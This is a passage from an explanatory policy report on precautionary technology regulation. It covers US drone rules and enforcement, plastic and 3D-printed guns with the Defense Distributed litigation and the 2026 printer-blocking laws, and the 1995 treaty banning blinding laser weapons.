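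The FAA also wants Remote ID to help with flights beyond the operator's sight, which delivery companies and pipeline inspectors need. GAO reported in February 2026 that operators still needed individual approval for these flights, through a waiver or exemption, and had to show how they would detect and avoid other aircraft. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) describes one such approval, which lets the company Skyways fly from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform to inspect a pipeline and simulate a delivery.

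In August 2025 the FAA proposed to replace this with a standard system, Part 108. Companies would get a permit or certificate for a type of operation and could then fly drones of up to 1,320 pounds below 400 feet. The company would be mainly responsible, instead of an individual pilot.

The proposal would also change which aircraft must give way. Under Part 107, a drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to the drone, though not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. In 2007 the drone operator was solely responsible for avoiding a collision. The proposal would shift part of that responsibility to pilots of small planes without transmitters, who may find it hard to see a drone in time. The FAA reopened the public consultation on this point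 in early 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, writes on behalf of the helicopter industry, whose pilots often fly low, and asks whether the final rule will keep them as safe as they are now.

The FAA missed Congress's first deadline for the rule, in September 2024, by almost eleven months. The second deadline, for issuing the final version, was 7 December 2026. The FAA sent that version to the White House for review on 10 July, and it was still under review on 3 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

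### Harm on record

Drones had killed someone in the United States before 2007, if model aircraft count as drones. During a half-time show at New York's Shea Stadium in 1979, a radio-controlled model built to look like a flying lawnmower crashed into the crowd and killed a spectator, John Bowen. The FAA's notice treats model aircraft as a kind of unmanned aircraft, but the agency left them almost unregulated. A larger drone, a border patrol Predator, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after its operator accidentally cut off the fuel, but it hurt nobody.

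Drones and model aircraft caused more harm while the commercial ban was in force. In September 2013 a model helicopter killed the 19-year-old who was flying it in a Brooklyn park. In June 2015 a drone hit a building during a parade in Seattle and fell on a woman, knocking her unconscious. The 2007 policy was precautionary for commercial drones, but the registration rule of December 2015 came after drones had begun to injure people.

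Midair collisions, the main fear from the start, took longer to appear. The first confirmed one in the United States was on 21 September 2017, when a hobbyist's drone hit an army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island. The operator had flown the drone about two and a half miles away, far out of his sight, and did not know about a temporary flight restriction in the area. He learned of the collision only when investigators contacted him. The helicopter landed safely with a damaged rotor blade.

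Other drones have come close to causing disasters. In December 2023 a drone struck a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers at Daytona Beach, Florida, and did about $60,000 of damage to its main rotor blade. Wallace and colleagues report that the drone's operator said he was filming for a construction company. On 7 January 2025 a drone became entangled with a paraglider, whose pilot had to make an emergency landing. Two days later another drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire near Los Angeles. The plane landed safely but was out of service for several days while the fire burned. The drone's operator, who had lost sight of it after launching it from a car park in Santa Monica, pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanour.

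None of these collisions killed anyone. But they happened often enough, and did enough damage, that luck probably had something to do with it.

Reports of near misses are much more numerous and less reliable. In 2015 the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, reviewed 764 incident reports released by the FAA and found that only 27 explicitly described a near miss. Researchers at Bard College counted differently, classing 327 of 921 incidents between December 2013 and September 2015 as close encounters, including 28 in which a pilot had manoeuvred to avoid a drone. A pilot who glimpses a small object at 150 miles an hour may mistake a bird or balloon for a drone. Pilots also cannot report drones they don't see, so the reports could overstate or understate the danger.

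### Pirker, SkyPan and Taylor

The legal basis of the commercial ban was weaker than the FAA suggested. In October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a foam aircraft weighing a few pounds around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video. The FAA proposed a $10,000 fine in 2013, accusing him of flying recklessly close to people and buildings. An administrative judge dismissed the case in March 2014. He held that the agency had never made an enforceable rule for model aircraft, and that the 2007 notice was only a statement of policy.

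The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals in such cases, reversed the judge that November. It held that Pirker's drone was an aircraft, so the ordinary ban on reckless flying applied. The ruling did not decide whether the FAA could forbid a careful flight merely because someone had paid for it. Pirker then settled for $1,100 without admitting guilt, and that question was never definitively answered.

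The FAA's largest early case ended in a similar compromise. In October 2015 it proposed to fine SkyPan, an aerial photography company in Chicago, $1.9 million for 65 unauthorised flights over Chicago and New York. SkyPan settled in January 2017 for $200,000, also without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to pay more if it broke the rules again. By then Part 107 had made much commercial drone photography lawful, though flights over those cities still needed permission.

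John Taylor, a model aircraft enthusiast, argued that section 336 barred the agency from making hobbyists register. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and struck down the requirement for hobbyists. Congress restored it seven months later, and in 2018 replaced section 336 with basic legal limits on hobby flying. A regulator that stretches old powers to cover a new technology can act quickly, but it may learn the limits of those powers only in court.

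### How many operators comply

Later penalties have been few. The FAA (2024) proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600. The largest fine listed was $32,700, for flying a drone that forced a sheriff's helicopter in Florida to abandon a search. The FAA (2026) announced 18 fines of up to $36,770 for violations between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots. Those fined had neither a Part 107 certificate nor a properly registered drone, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site.

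Americans owned about 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022, according to an FAA forecast. An offender's chance of a fine was tiny unless almost all of those drones flew lawfully. The agency can punish the worst cases severely. It fined a Colorado property developer $270,000 for using drones to harass homeless people, and it barred a Philadelphia pilot from flying after years of violations, DroneXL reports. A 2026 policy also requires legal action when a flight endangers the public or breaks an airspace restriction, but the FAA can act only on flights it knows about.

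There is direct evidence that violations are common. An Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, reported in General Aviation News (2020), found that only 19 of 271 detected flights had the FAA's approval for where and when they took place, and that about a third were too high. Wallace and his colleagues later used Remote ID receivers, mostly in Indiana, to track 6,037 flights, of which 12.9 per cent reached at least 500 feet. A few of these may have been legal flights near tall buildings. But the receivers detected only drones broadcasting Remote ID, so the data left out anyone who ignored the requirement to broadcast it.

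One of the signals came from a drone that hit a skyscraper in Indianapolis in February 2024 and fell 658 feet to the ground, reaching about 66 miles an hour. It weighed roughly 249 grams, just below the weight at which a hobbyist has to register a drone. The researchers found the crash in their data and could not tell whether it had damaged the building.

Compliance with Remote ID is harder to measure. In April 2025, more than a year after the grace period ended, owners had listed Remote ID equipment for half of the 415,095 drones registered for use under Part 107 and 31 per cent of the 456,169 recreational registrations. These figures are self-reported. Some of the other drones may have been unused or flying legally at approved sites, and some of the listed equipment may not have been switched on. Rupprecht Law, a firm that specialises in drones, examined registered aircraft from four manufacturers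 and found that 62 per cent appeared not to comply. Those four may not be typical, but all the figures suggest that at least a large minority of owners had not complied.

### Whether the police can use Remote ID

A broadcast is useful only if someone can receive it and find out whose drone it is. GAO's *Drones* (2024) reports that state, local and tribal police forces knew little about Remote ID. An officer who picked up a drone's number still had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also dealt with matters such as drug smuggling. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, while most of the flights that Wallace and colleagues tracked lasted less than 35 minutes.

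All seven police agencies that GAO interviewed said they would need the owner's details in real time. By January 2026 the FAA had since built a system that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and in March it showed police a tool for using the system at a conference in Virginia. But GAO still listed its recommendation on the Department of Homeland Security's app for police as open, although the department had expected to finish in August 2025. Remote ID also works only within about ten miles of a receiver, and the country has no single network of receivers.

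The FAA therefore controls drones much less firmly than nuclear regulators control reactors. It can withhold a certificate from a delivery company, which has customers, investors and a fixed address, but a hobbyist with a drone from a shop needs nothing further from the agency to take off. For years the Chinese manufacturer DJI, whose drones dominate the American market, partly filled this gap with geofencing, software that stopped its drones from entering restricted zones. This physical control worked on nearly every flight, but it depended on DJI's choice to keep it. In January 2025 the company dropped the automatic blocks in the United States, and its software now only warns the pilot.

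### Lost services and research abroad

The commercial ban probably held back little work in its first few years, when small drones were expensive and hard to fly. Cheap, stable camera drones became common around 2013, so the ban held back ordinary work most in the three years or so before Part 107. During that time, farmers, estate agents and roof inspectors could buy a suitable drone but could not lawfully use it for business without an exemption.

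Some drone research moved abroad. Google tested delivery drones in Australia in 2014. In March 2015 Amazon's policy chief, Paul Misener, told a Senate committee that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that Amazon no longer used that model and was already testing better ones in other countries. Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in England in December 2016.

The industry's estimates of the total loss are much less convincing. In 2013 its trade association claimed that every year of delay cost the American economy more than $10 billion. The association based this figure on a forecast of sales and the further spending they would generate, most of it in farming, without accounting for what customers would otherwise have done with the money. In 2020 another industry group, the Commercial Drone Alliance, blamed the FAA's caution on a lack of data about low-altitude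 flights and warned that the United States could fall behind. That explanation is plausible, but the group's proposed remedy, a national study of the risks, was also fairly cautious.

The strongest evidence of what Americans may have missed comes from Rwanda, where Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood to hospitals by drone in 2016. A 2022 study in The Lancet Global Health found that the drones were on average more than an hour faster than road transport and that hospitals threw away less expired blood. American hospitals have better roads and larger stocks, so they would gain less. The United States also has far more small planes and helicopters flying at low altitude, which is a good reason to approve drone deliveries more slowly than Rwanda did.

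Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects Part 108 to transform emergency response, inspection and logistics. If that is even partly right, the benefits lost by waiting are now mostly in flights beyond the operator's sight, where the case for caution is also stronger. The operators in both the 2017 helicopter collision and the 2025 firefighting accident had lost sight of their drones. But neither had the equipment, training or permission that a delivery company has for flying that far, so their accidents are weak evidence against licensing such companies.

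The original line between hobby and commercial flying is harder to defend. Wallace and colleagues found that two drone models they think are used mainly by businesses were less likely than average to fly above 500 feet, and that the higher flights seemed to be mostly recreational. They could not confirm the purpose of any flight, and businesses may be careful partly because they can lose a licence. But a test and a licence could have provided that incentive in 2007, without a ban on paid work.

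## 3D-printed guns

In November 1988 Congress banned guns that metal detectors could not detect, although federal officials had testified that no such gun existed. By 2013 anyone with a 3D printer and a digital design could make a pistol almost entirely out of plastic. American governments have since tried to control the design files, the parts and, in 2026, the printers.

### A ban on a gun that nobody made

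The 1988 ban began with a scare about the Glock 17, an Austrian pistol with a plastic frame. It contained more than a pound of metal, but in February 1986 Representative Mario Biaggi got a dismantled one past security at the Capitol. The plastic frame did not set off the metal detector, and the metal parts looked harmless on the X-ray screen. At a hearing that May, the FAA's head of security, Billie Vincent, blamed a similar failure at an airport on the equipment operator (House Judiciary Committee, *Firearms That Can Escape Detection*, 1986).

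William Hughes, who chaired the hearing, was more worried about a future gun with no metal in it. Phillip McGuire of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) said in a written statement that there was no evidence that a gun that could pass undetected through ordinary screening existed or was feasible. Vincent agreed that none existed. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that strong enough plastics were already available, and that Byron's, a small Florida company, claimed to be a year or two away from producing a plastic pistol. Under questioning, McGuire conceded that the technology existed and that such guns would eventually be made.

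McGuire still preferred better screening to a ban, since American law could not stop people from making plastic guns abroad or illegally at home. Hughes accepted this, but airports had no equipment that could reliably detect a gun without metal, and he did not want such guns to appear before airports had it. This was a good argument for a temporary ban, which would also do little harm while nobody was selling the guns. McGuire told the Senate in July 1987 that there was still no evidence of an undetectable gun, according to the Independence Institute's *The 1986 Plastic Gun Panic*. The following April, Hughes predicted that plastic guns "will become the weapons of choice for terrorists and criminals", according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs Five-Year Ban on Plastic Firearms*.

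The ban was therefore precautionary. It was unclear whether anyone would manage to make a plastic gun, but the danger was easy to understand. Hijackers had used ordinary guns for decades, and nobody doubted that a plastic one could kill.

### The minimum-metal test

The U.S. Congress' *Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988* (1988) makes it a crime to make, import, sell or possess a gun that fails either of two tests:

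- **Metal detector.** Without its grips, stock and magazine, the gun must be at least as detectable as the "Security Exemplar", a piece of stainless steel shaped like a handgun and weighing 3.7 ounces (about 105 grams).
- **X-ray.** The barrel, the slide or cylinder, and the frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism) must each show up in their true shape on an airport X-ray machine.

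The National Rifle Association had wanted a ban with no fixed amount of metal. Attorney General Edwin Meese supported that version until a study by his own department changed his mind, according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *A Switch on Plastic Guns*. The fixed standard was the better choice because an inspector can put a suspect gun and the exemplar through the same machine and compare the results. McGuire had complained in 1986 that earlier bills did not define "readily detectable."

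Breaking the law carries up to five years in prison. Congress exempted existing guns and guns made for the military or intelligence agencies, and it let manufacturers test prototypes. It also told the government to lower the required amount of metal if detectors improved. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Undetectable Firearms Act* (2024), the Act did not ban any mass-produced gun, including the Glock. Byron's had given up its plastic pistol by June 1989, according to a report to the Virginia General Assembly, but it is unclear whether the ban contributed.

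The Act was to expire after ten years. Congress renewed it in 1998, 2003 and 2013, and again in March 2024, which keeps it in force until 2031, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. Legislators may not have reconsidered the Act very carefully each time, though an expiry date is supposed to make them do so. The 1998 renewal was a single sentence in a 920-page spending bill, according to the consultancy Orchid Advisors, and the 2024 renewal was also part of a spending package.

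Prosecutors have made little use of the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no federal case between 2000 and 2016 with a violation of the Act among its five leading charges, though courts convicted 146 people under the Act's penalty clause between 2000 and 2022, about six a year. Rick Vasquez, a former ATF firearms expert, considers enforcement largely symbolic, according to NCJA's *Congress Renews Decades-Old Ban on Undetectable Firearms*. The Act also does not say that the metal it requires must be in a working part of the gun. That mattered little while guns came from factories, which the government could inspect, but it matters more when people make guns at home.

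### The Liberator files

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, posted the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2018) says the design appears to comply with the 1988 Act because it includes the required steel. So even a company that opposed gun control took account of the minimum-metal test. But the government could not know whether people who printed the pistol would include the steel.

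Within days the State Department told Wilson to take the files down while it decided whether he needed an export licence. Its arms export rules covered technical data as well as weapons, and it treated posting a file online as an export because foreigners could download it. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days, Forbes reported, and others soon posted copies elsewhere.

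Export licensing was a poor way to control the files. The State Department did not object to Americans sharing them within the United States, and it could not recover copies people already had. Removing a file from one website leaves those copies in place, whereas a nuclear regulator can stop a reactor by withdrawing its licence.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the department was censoring it. In September 2016 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, in New Orleans, refused by two votes to one to let the company publish while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files published now would stay online for good even if the company later lost. This is much like the argument for special precautions against irreversible harm, but copies had already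 been online for three years, which weakened the majority's reasoning. Judge Edith Jones dissented, calling the department's demand an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018.

The Trump administration then reversed the government's position. In a settlement that became public in July 2018, the State Department agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states and the District of Columbia immediately sued. On 31 July, the day before the company had said it would publish in full, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the settlement. He ruled the following year that the State Department had acted unlawfully because it had not explained why files it had called dangerous for five years were now harmless. In the meantime, the company sold the files by post on USB drives and memory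 cards.

The administration also moved most non-military guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which are generally looser. The 2020 rules made an exception for printed guns, requiring a licence to post files online without restriction if a printer could use them directly to make a gun, frame or receiver. Lasnik blocked the move for these files too, but in April 2021 another appeals court overruled him because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Defense Distributed has been publishing its files online again since 2020. It screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence.

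### Whether a design file is speech

New Jersey restricted the sharing of files between Americans, which the export rules could not do. Its attorney general threatened Defense Distributed with legal action in July 2018. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey a digital file that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The state also made it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, said that the restriction on files violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

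A court has to settle two questions in such a case. It first decides whether the First Amendment covers the material at all, and only then whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. Three federal appeals courts had considered computer code around the year 2000:

- In *Bernstein*, a case about encryption, judges held that source code, the version of a program that people can read, was speech because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion.
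- In *Junger*, judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.
- In *Corley*, judges accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech between programmers but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the code did.

The Third Circuit ruled unanimously for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* in February 2026. Krause (2026), writing for the court, held that the First Amendment can cover code but not purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. She rejected the comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she noted that kicking someone in the shins is a good way to communicate the idea of kicking but is not protected speech. She also cited decisions that treat aeronautical charts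 more like compasses than books, although the charts contain information.

Under this test, a judge must consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use it and what ideas, if any, it conveys. Krause did not apply the test to the Liberator because the complaint had grouped printable designs with unrestricted files, plain text about gun laws, and had not explained what each kind of file did or expressed. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would be justified if they are.

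Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, describes the dismissal as upholding the restrictions. It left them in force, but a better-prepared plaintiff could still challenge them. The Second Amendment Foundation complains in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. That complaint has some merit, but the trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add the missing facts and they had refused.

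The test will be hard to apply to real gun files. An engineer who opens a design, measures the parts and argues with a colleague about how to improve them is using the file much as Bernstein's cryptographers used source code. Someone else may send the same file to a printer without looking at it. The publisher cannot know which kind of user will download it. Under the simpler approach in *Corley*, a court accepts that the files are speech and asks whether the state has a good enough reason to restrict what they do. New Jersey might well win on that basis too.

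After the Third Circuit refused to rehear their case, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". A decision could also affect free-speech challenges to AI rules.

### Harm on record

When the State Department wrote to Wilson in 2013, nobody was known to have been hurt by a printed gun. One of the first killings connected with the technology came in October 2019, when a gunman who had tried to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, shot two people dead nearby. He carried several homemade guns, some with printed parts, but the guns were largely metal, and he might have been able to carry out the attack without a printer.

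The best-known case is the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, on a New York street in December 2024. Police say the weapon was probably a 3D-printed gun. When they arrested Luigi Mangione five days later, they found a partly printed pistol and a silencer in his backpack. He pleaded not guilty to murder.

American statistics do not show how common such cases are. In 2017 police told federal authorities about roughly 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes. By 2023 the yearly figure was nearly 27,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*. People often call these weapons ghost guns because they have no serial number and police cannot easily trace them. The figures are good evidence of a growing problem with homemade guns, but they do not separate printed guns from those assembled from kits of factory-made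 parts. Some of the 17-fold rise may reflect police getting better at recognising and reporting homemade guns.

Individual police raids provide other evidence. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, cites one in San Jose, California, where police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom. Police also increasingly find printed conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* reports that police in Sunbury, Pennsylvania, found nearly two dozen of these devices in one investigation.

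Congress was right in 1988 that plastic guns would come, but it feared guns that metal detectors would miss, and little of this fits that fear. The pistol police found on Mangione had a metal slide and barrel, so it should have set off an airport metal detector. The main danger turned out to be different. Printed guns attract criminals mainly because they can get one without a background check or a serial number, and the 1988 Act does nothing about either.

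### Kits and *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Federal law generally allows people who may own a gun to make one for themselves without a licence or a serial number. For years companies took advantage of this by selling kits that a buyer could turn into a working gun with ordinary tools. The companies argued that the kits were not yet guns and that they therefore did not have to add serial numbers or run background checks on buyers.

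In 2022 ATF issued a rule that treated many of these kits as guns. The Supreme Court kept the rule in force while manufacturers and gun owners challenged it. The Associated Press' *The Supreme Court orders makers of gun parts to comply with rules* reported that in October 2023 the Court ordered two online sellers, one of them Defense Distributed, to comply. In March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law already covered weapons that can readily be converted to fire, and that at least some kits clearly met that description. He left open the possibility that the rule goes too far for other products.

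Police were already recovering thousands of these guns a year when ATF wrote the kit rule, so the rule is not precautionary. It gives regulators a much better point of control than the export rules do, because a company that sells kits has an address, stock and customers. But it does little about someone who prints a frame at home from a spool of plastic, because no one sells that person anything the law would treat as a gun. If kits become harder to buy, some people may print frames instead.

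### The printer laws of 2026

Everytown counts eleven states that generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more that require them to have serial numbers. These laws are hard to enforce against people who print guns at home, and in 2026 New York and California turned to regulating the printers themselves.

New York's law, signed in May, could require 3D printers sold for homes and businesses to include technology that blocks the printing of guns. A panel of experts must first develop standards. The requirement will begin in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the panel decides the technology is not ready.

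Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, AB 2047, on 26 September. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which several things have to happen before any manufacturer must do anything:

1. By July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must begin checking every three months whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology in 3D printers.
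2. If ASTM has done so, and the standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum requirements.
3. One year after that, it becomes illegal to sell a printer in California that does not meet them.

If ASTM published a standard in time for a check in July 2027, the sales ban could begin as late as July 2030. If the standard appeared just before July 2029, the ban might not begin until mid-2032. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look for one, and the ban may never begin. This is the reverse of a moratorium, because California will restrict sales only after a condition is met. ASTM, a private organisation, has much of the power to decide whether that happens.

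The final law is weaker than earlier versions. Legislators removed fines of up to $25,000 per violation, and the final text sets no penalty of its own. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* points out that people who already own a printer may keep using it unchanged. But they might not be able to sell it, because the law bans the sale of printers without the technology and makes no exception for second-hand ones. The law itself exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for films and other entertainment, though the department may add more exemptions.

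### How file-matching is meant to work

A printer with blocking technology would have to run each design through software that looks for gun parts before printing it. One method compares an object's shape, dimensions and other features with a library of known gun designs and blocks anything too similar. Another uses software trained on examples to judge what an object is. Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph.

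Either method will sometimes block a harmless object (a false positive) or let a gun part through (a false negative). Many household and mechanical parts, such as tubes, brackets and levers, resemble gun parts. Making the method stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of AB 2047 shows that legislators expected both kinds of error and would have had the state set an acceptable rate for each.

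Even a low rate of false positives could be a serious nuisance because so few people print guns. Suppose Californians print a million objects, 100 of which are gun parts. Software that catches 95 per cent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else would stop 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. More than 99 per cent of the blocked jobs would be harmless. These figures are invented and the real error rates are unknown, but most blocked jobs will be harmless unless false positives are extremely rare. The nuisance would then depend largely on how quickly users could get a mistaken block lifted.

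The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes requiring 3D printers to have blocking software. It said in June that "there is no world where the mandated technology actually works as intended", TechRadar reports. Rory Mir of the EFF told the Associated Press that such software ends up blocking a lot of lawful speech, and that sending designs to an online service for checking would expose people's private and commercial work. The privacy problem is real, but a printer that checked files itself would not have to send them anywhere. The EFF also objected to a clause that would have made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking system. It argued that the clause would effectively have criminalised third-party open-source printer software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Legislators dropped the clause, so this objection no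 longer applies to California's law.

Experts disagree about whether the technology is ready. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio shape-search software company, says it is, but his company could profit from the requirement. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, expects criminals to get round the technology and calls the legislation "more of a political statement than anything else". His association supports both states' laws, so he has less reason to exaggerate the technology's faults.

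Supporters can reply that blocking technology need not stop every criminal to be useful. It might stop a teenager who downloads a well-known design on impulse, even if it does not stop a determined gunsmith. That is plausible, but for years the technology would apply only to new machines. Decker estimates that the number of 3D printers in the world has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than three million. California could have imposed this requirement far more easily when the Liberator appeared, though it would have had less evidence that it needed to.

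### Enforcement in Japan and Britain

Japan and Britain already prohibited people from making guns without permission, so neither had to decide whether a printed gun was a new kind of weapon. Because an unlicensed gun is illegal there however it was made, police do not have to show that a printed gun lacks a serial number or that its owner has a criminal record.

In May 2014, a year after the Liberator appeared, Japanese police arrested Yoshitomo Imura, a 27-year-old employee of a technical college. They found five printed guns, at least two of which could fire lethal rounds. That October a court in Yokohama sentenced him to two years in prison. He had not hurt anyone, and police found no ammunition. In most American states at the time, a person with a clean record could have made the same guns legally if they contained enough metal.

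In 2019 Tendai Muswere, a London student, became the first person in Britain convicted of printing a gun. Police had found parts of the gun in 2017 while searching his flat for drugs. He said they were for a university film project, but he pleaded guilty to making a firearm and received three years in prison. In a later case, an undercover officer joined the online chat of a far-right group in northern England. Police arrested members of the group in 2021 and found an unfinished printed gun at the home of two of them.

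These cases show that prosecutors can win easily once police find a gun, but finding one is as hard in Britain or Japan as in the United States. Imura had posted videos of his guns online, and police found Muswere's while looking for something else. Someone who prints a gun and never mentions it may escape notice under any law.

Britain and Japan also control ammunition, which is much harder to make at home than a plastic frame. British buyers generally need a certificate for it, and Japan's rules are stricter still. These controls can restrict the use of printed guns even when the authorities have not found the printer, the file or the gun. American federal law, by contrast, does not require a licence to buy most ammunition.

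Even strict controls on guns and ammunition can fail. In July 2022 a man shot dead Japan's former prime minister, Shinzo Abe, with a homemade gun and ammunition. He built the gun from metal pipes and did not need a 3D printer. Two years later Japan tightened its gun law and made it a crime to encourage illegal gun possession, for example by publishing instructions for making guns online.

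## Blinding laser weapons and mirror bacteria: bans before first use

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, although no army had used one on a battlefield. In July 2026 the United States prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Both rules aim to stop something from ever being used or made, whereas reactor and drone operators can usually go ahead once they have met set conditions. The two rules therefore resemble a ban on a kind of AI that nobody has built more closely than a licensing scheme does.

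### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies had long used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so even a beam too weak to burn skin can destroy a person's central vision, and surgeons cannot repair the damage. This danger was well understood, but most governments doubted that anyone would build a weapon to exploit it.

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the question as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most states thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one of the meetings compared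 blindness with other war injuries.

Opponents of a ban had a point, since the laws of war let a soldier shoot an enemy dead. But their argument assumes that lasers would replace bullets, when an army could use both, and a blinded soldier is easier to shoot. The ICRC relied on an older rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. It also expected the lasers to spread widely because they were small arms.

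Two products that appeared in 1995 made the threat harder to dismiss. Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, describing it in a leaflet as a way to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

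The United States was at first the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any treaty on blinding lasers. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", as Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten active or dormant American laser programmes, which prompted a Pentagon review. By the end of July, 51 members of Congress had signed a letter in favour of a ban. On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and said he supported negotiating a treaty. The army was ordered to cancel its rifle-mounted system on 5 October, and eight days later a conference in Vienna adopted the ban as Protocol IV to the 1980 Convention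 on Certain Conventional Weapons.

According to Doswald-Beck, blinding lasers were the first weapon since small exploding bullets in 1868 that states banned before anyone used it in battle. She knows of only one deployment before the ban, on British warships in the early 1980s.

### What Protocol IV covers

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is short, and its prohibitions are narrow.

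| Activity | Status under Protocol IV |
|---|---|
| Using a laser weapon designed to blind people permanently | Prohibited, even if it has other functions |
| Transferring such a weapon to anyone | Prohibited |
| Developing, making or storing one | Not covered |
| Dazzling people temporarily | Allowed |
| Blinding someone incidentally with a range-finder or other lawful laser | Allowed, but states must take feasible precautions |
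| Using lasers against optical equipment | Allowed |

The delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans thought it covered a weapon for which blinding was one function among several, while the French took it to mean "exclusively". The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text. The text also defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 measured using both eyes. A specialist had told the delegates that this scale suits cataracts better than laser injuries, which can destroy one part of the visual field and spare the rest. A few delegations insisted on a figure anyway, and one said its weapons designers needed it.

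The largest gap in the ban is its exception for lasers used against optical equipment. A laser damages a camera, but its beam passes through binoculars, leaving them intact and blinding the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception does not cover this because the blinding would be deliberate, but an army could claim it was targeting the binoculars. Dazzlers raise a similar problem, because a laser that dazzles at long range can blind at short range.

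Ten states wanted to prohibit production as well. Four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed an article under which states would consult each other about compliance, but the conference dropped it, also for lack of time. The protocol therefore has no inspectors, no declarations of stocks and no agreed way to investigate a complaint.

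### Compliance since 1995

Protocol IV came into force in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it, including China, Russia and the United States. Doswald-Beck had already written in 1996 that Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its weapon, and that she had no evidence of similar programmes elsewhere.

Later complaints have mostly concerned lasers that dazzle. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two American airmen, which China denied. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding the crew of one of its vessels. Neither complaint involved permanent blindness, so neither would show a clear breach of the ban even if accurate.

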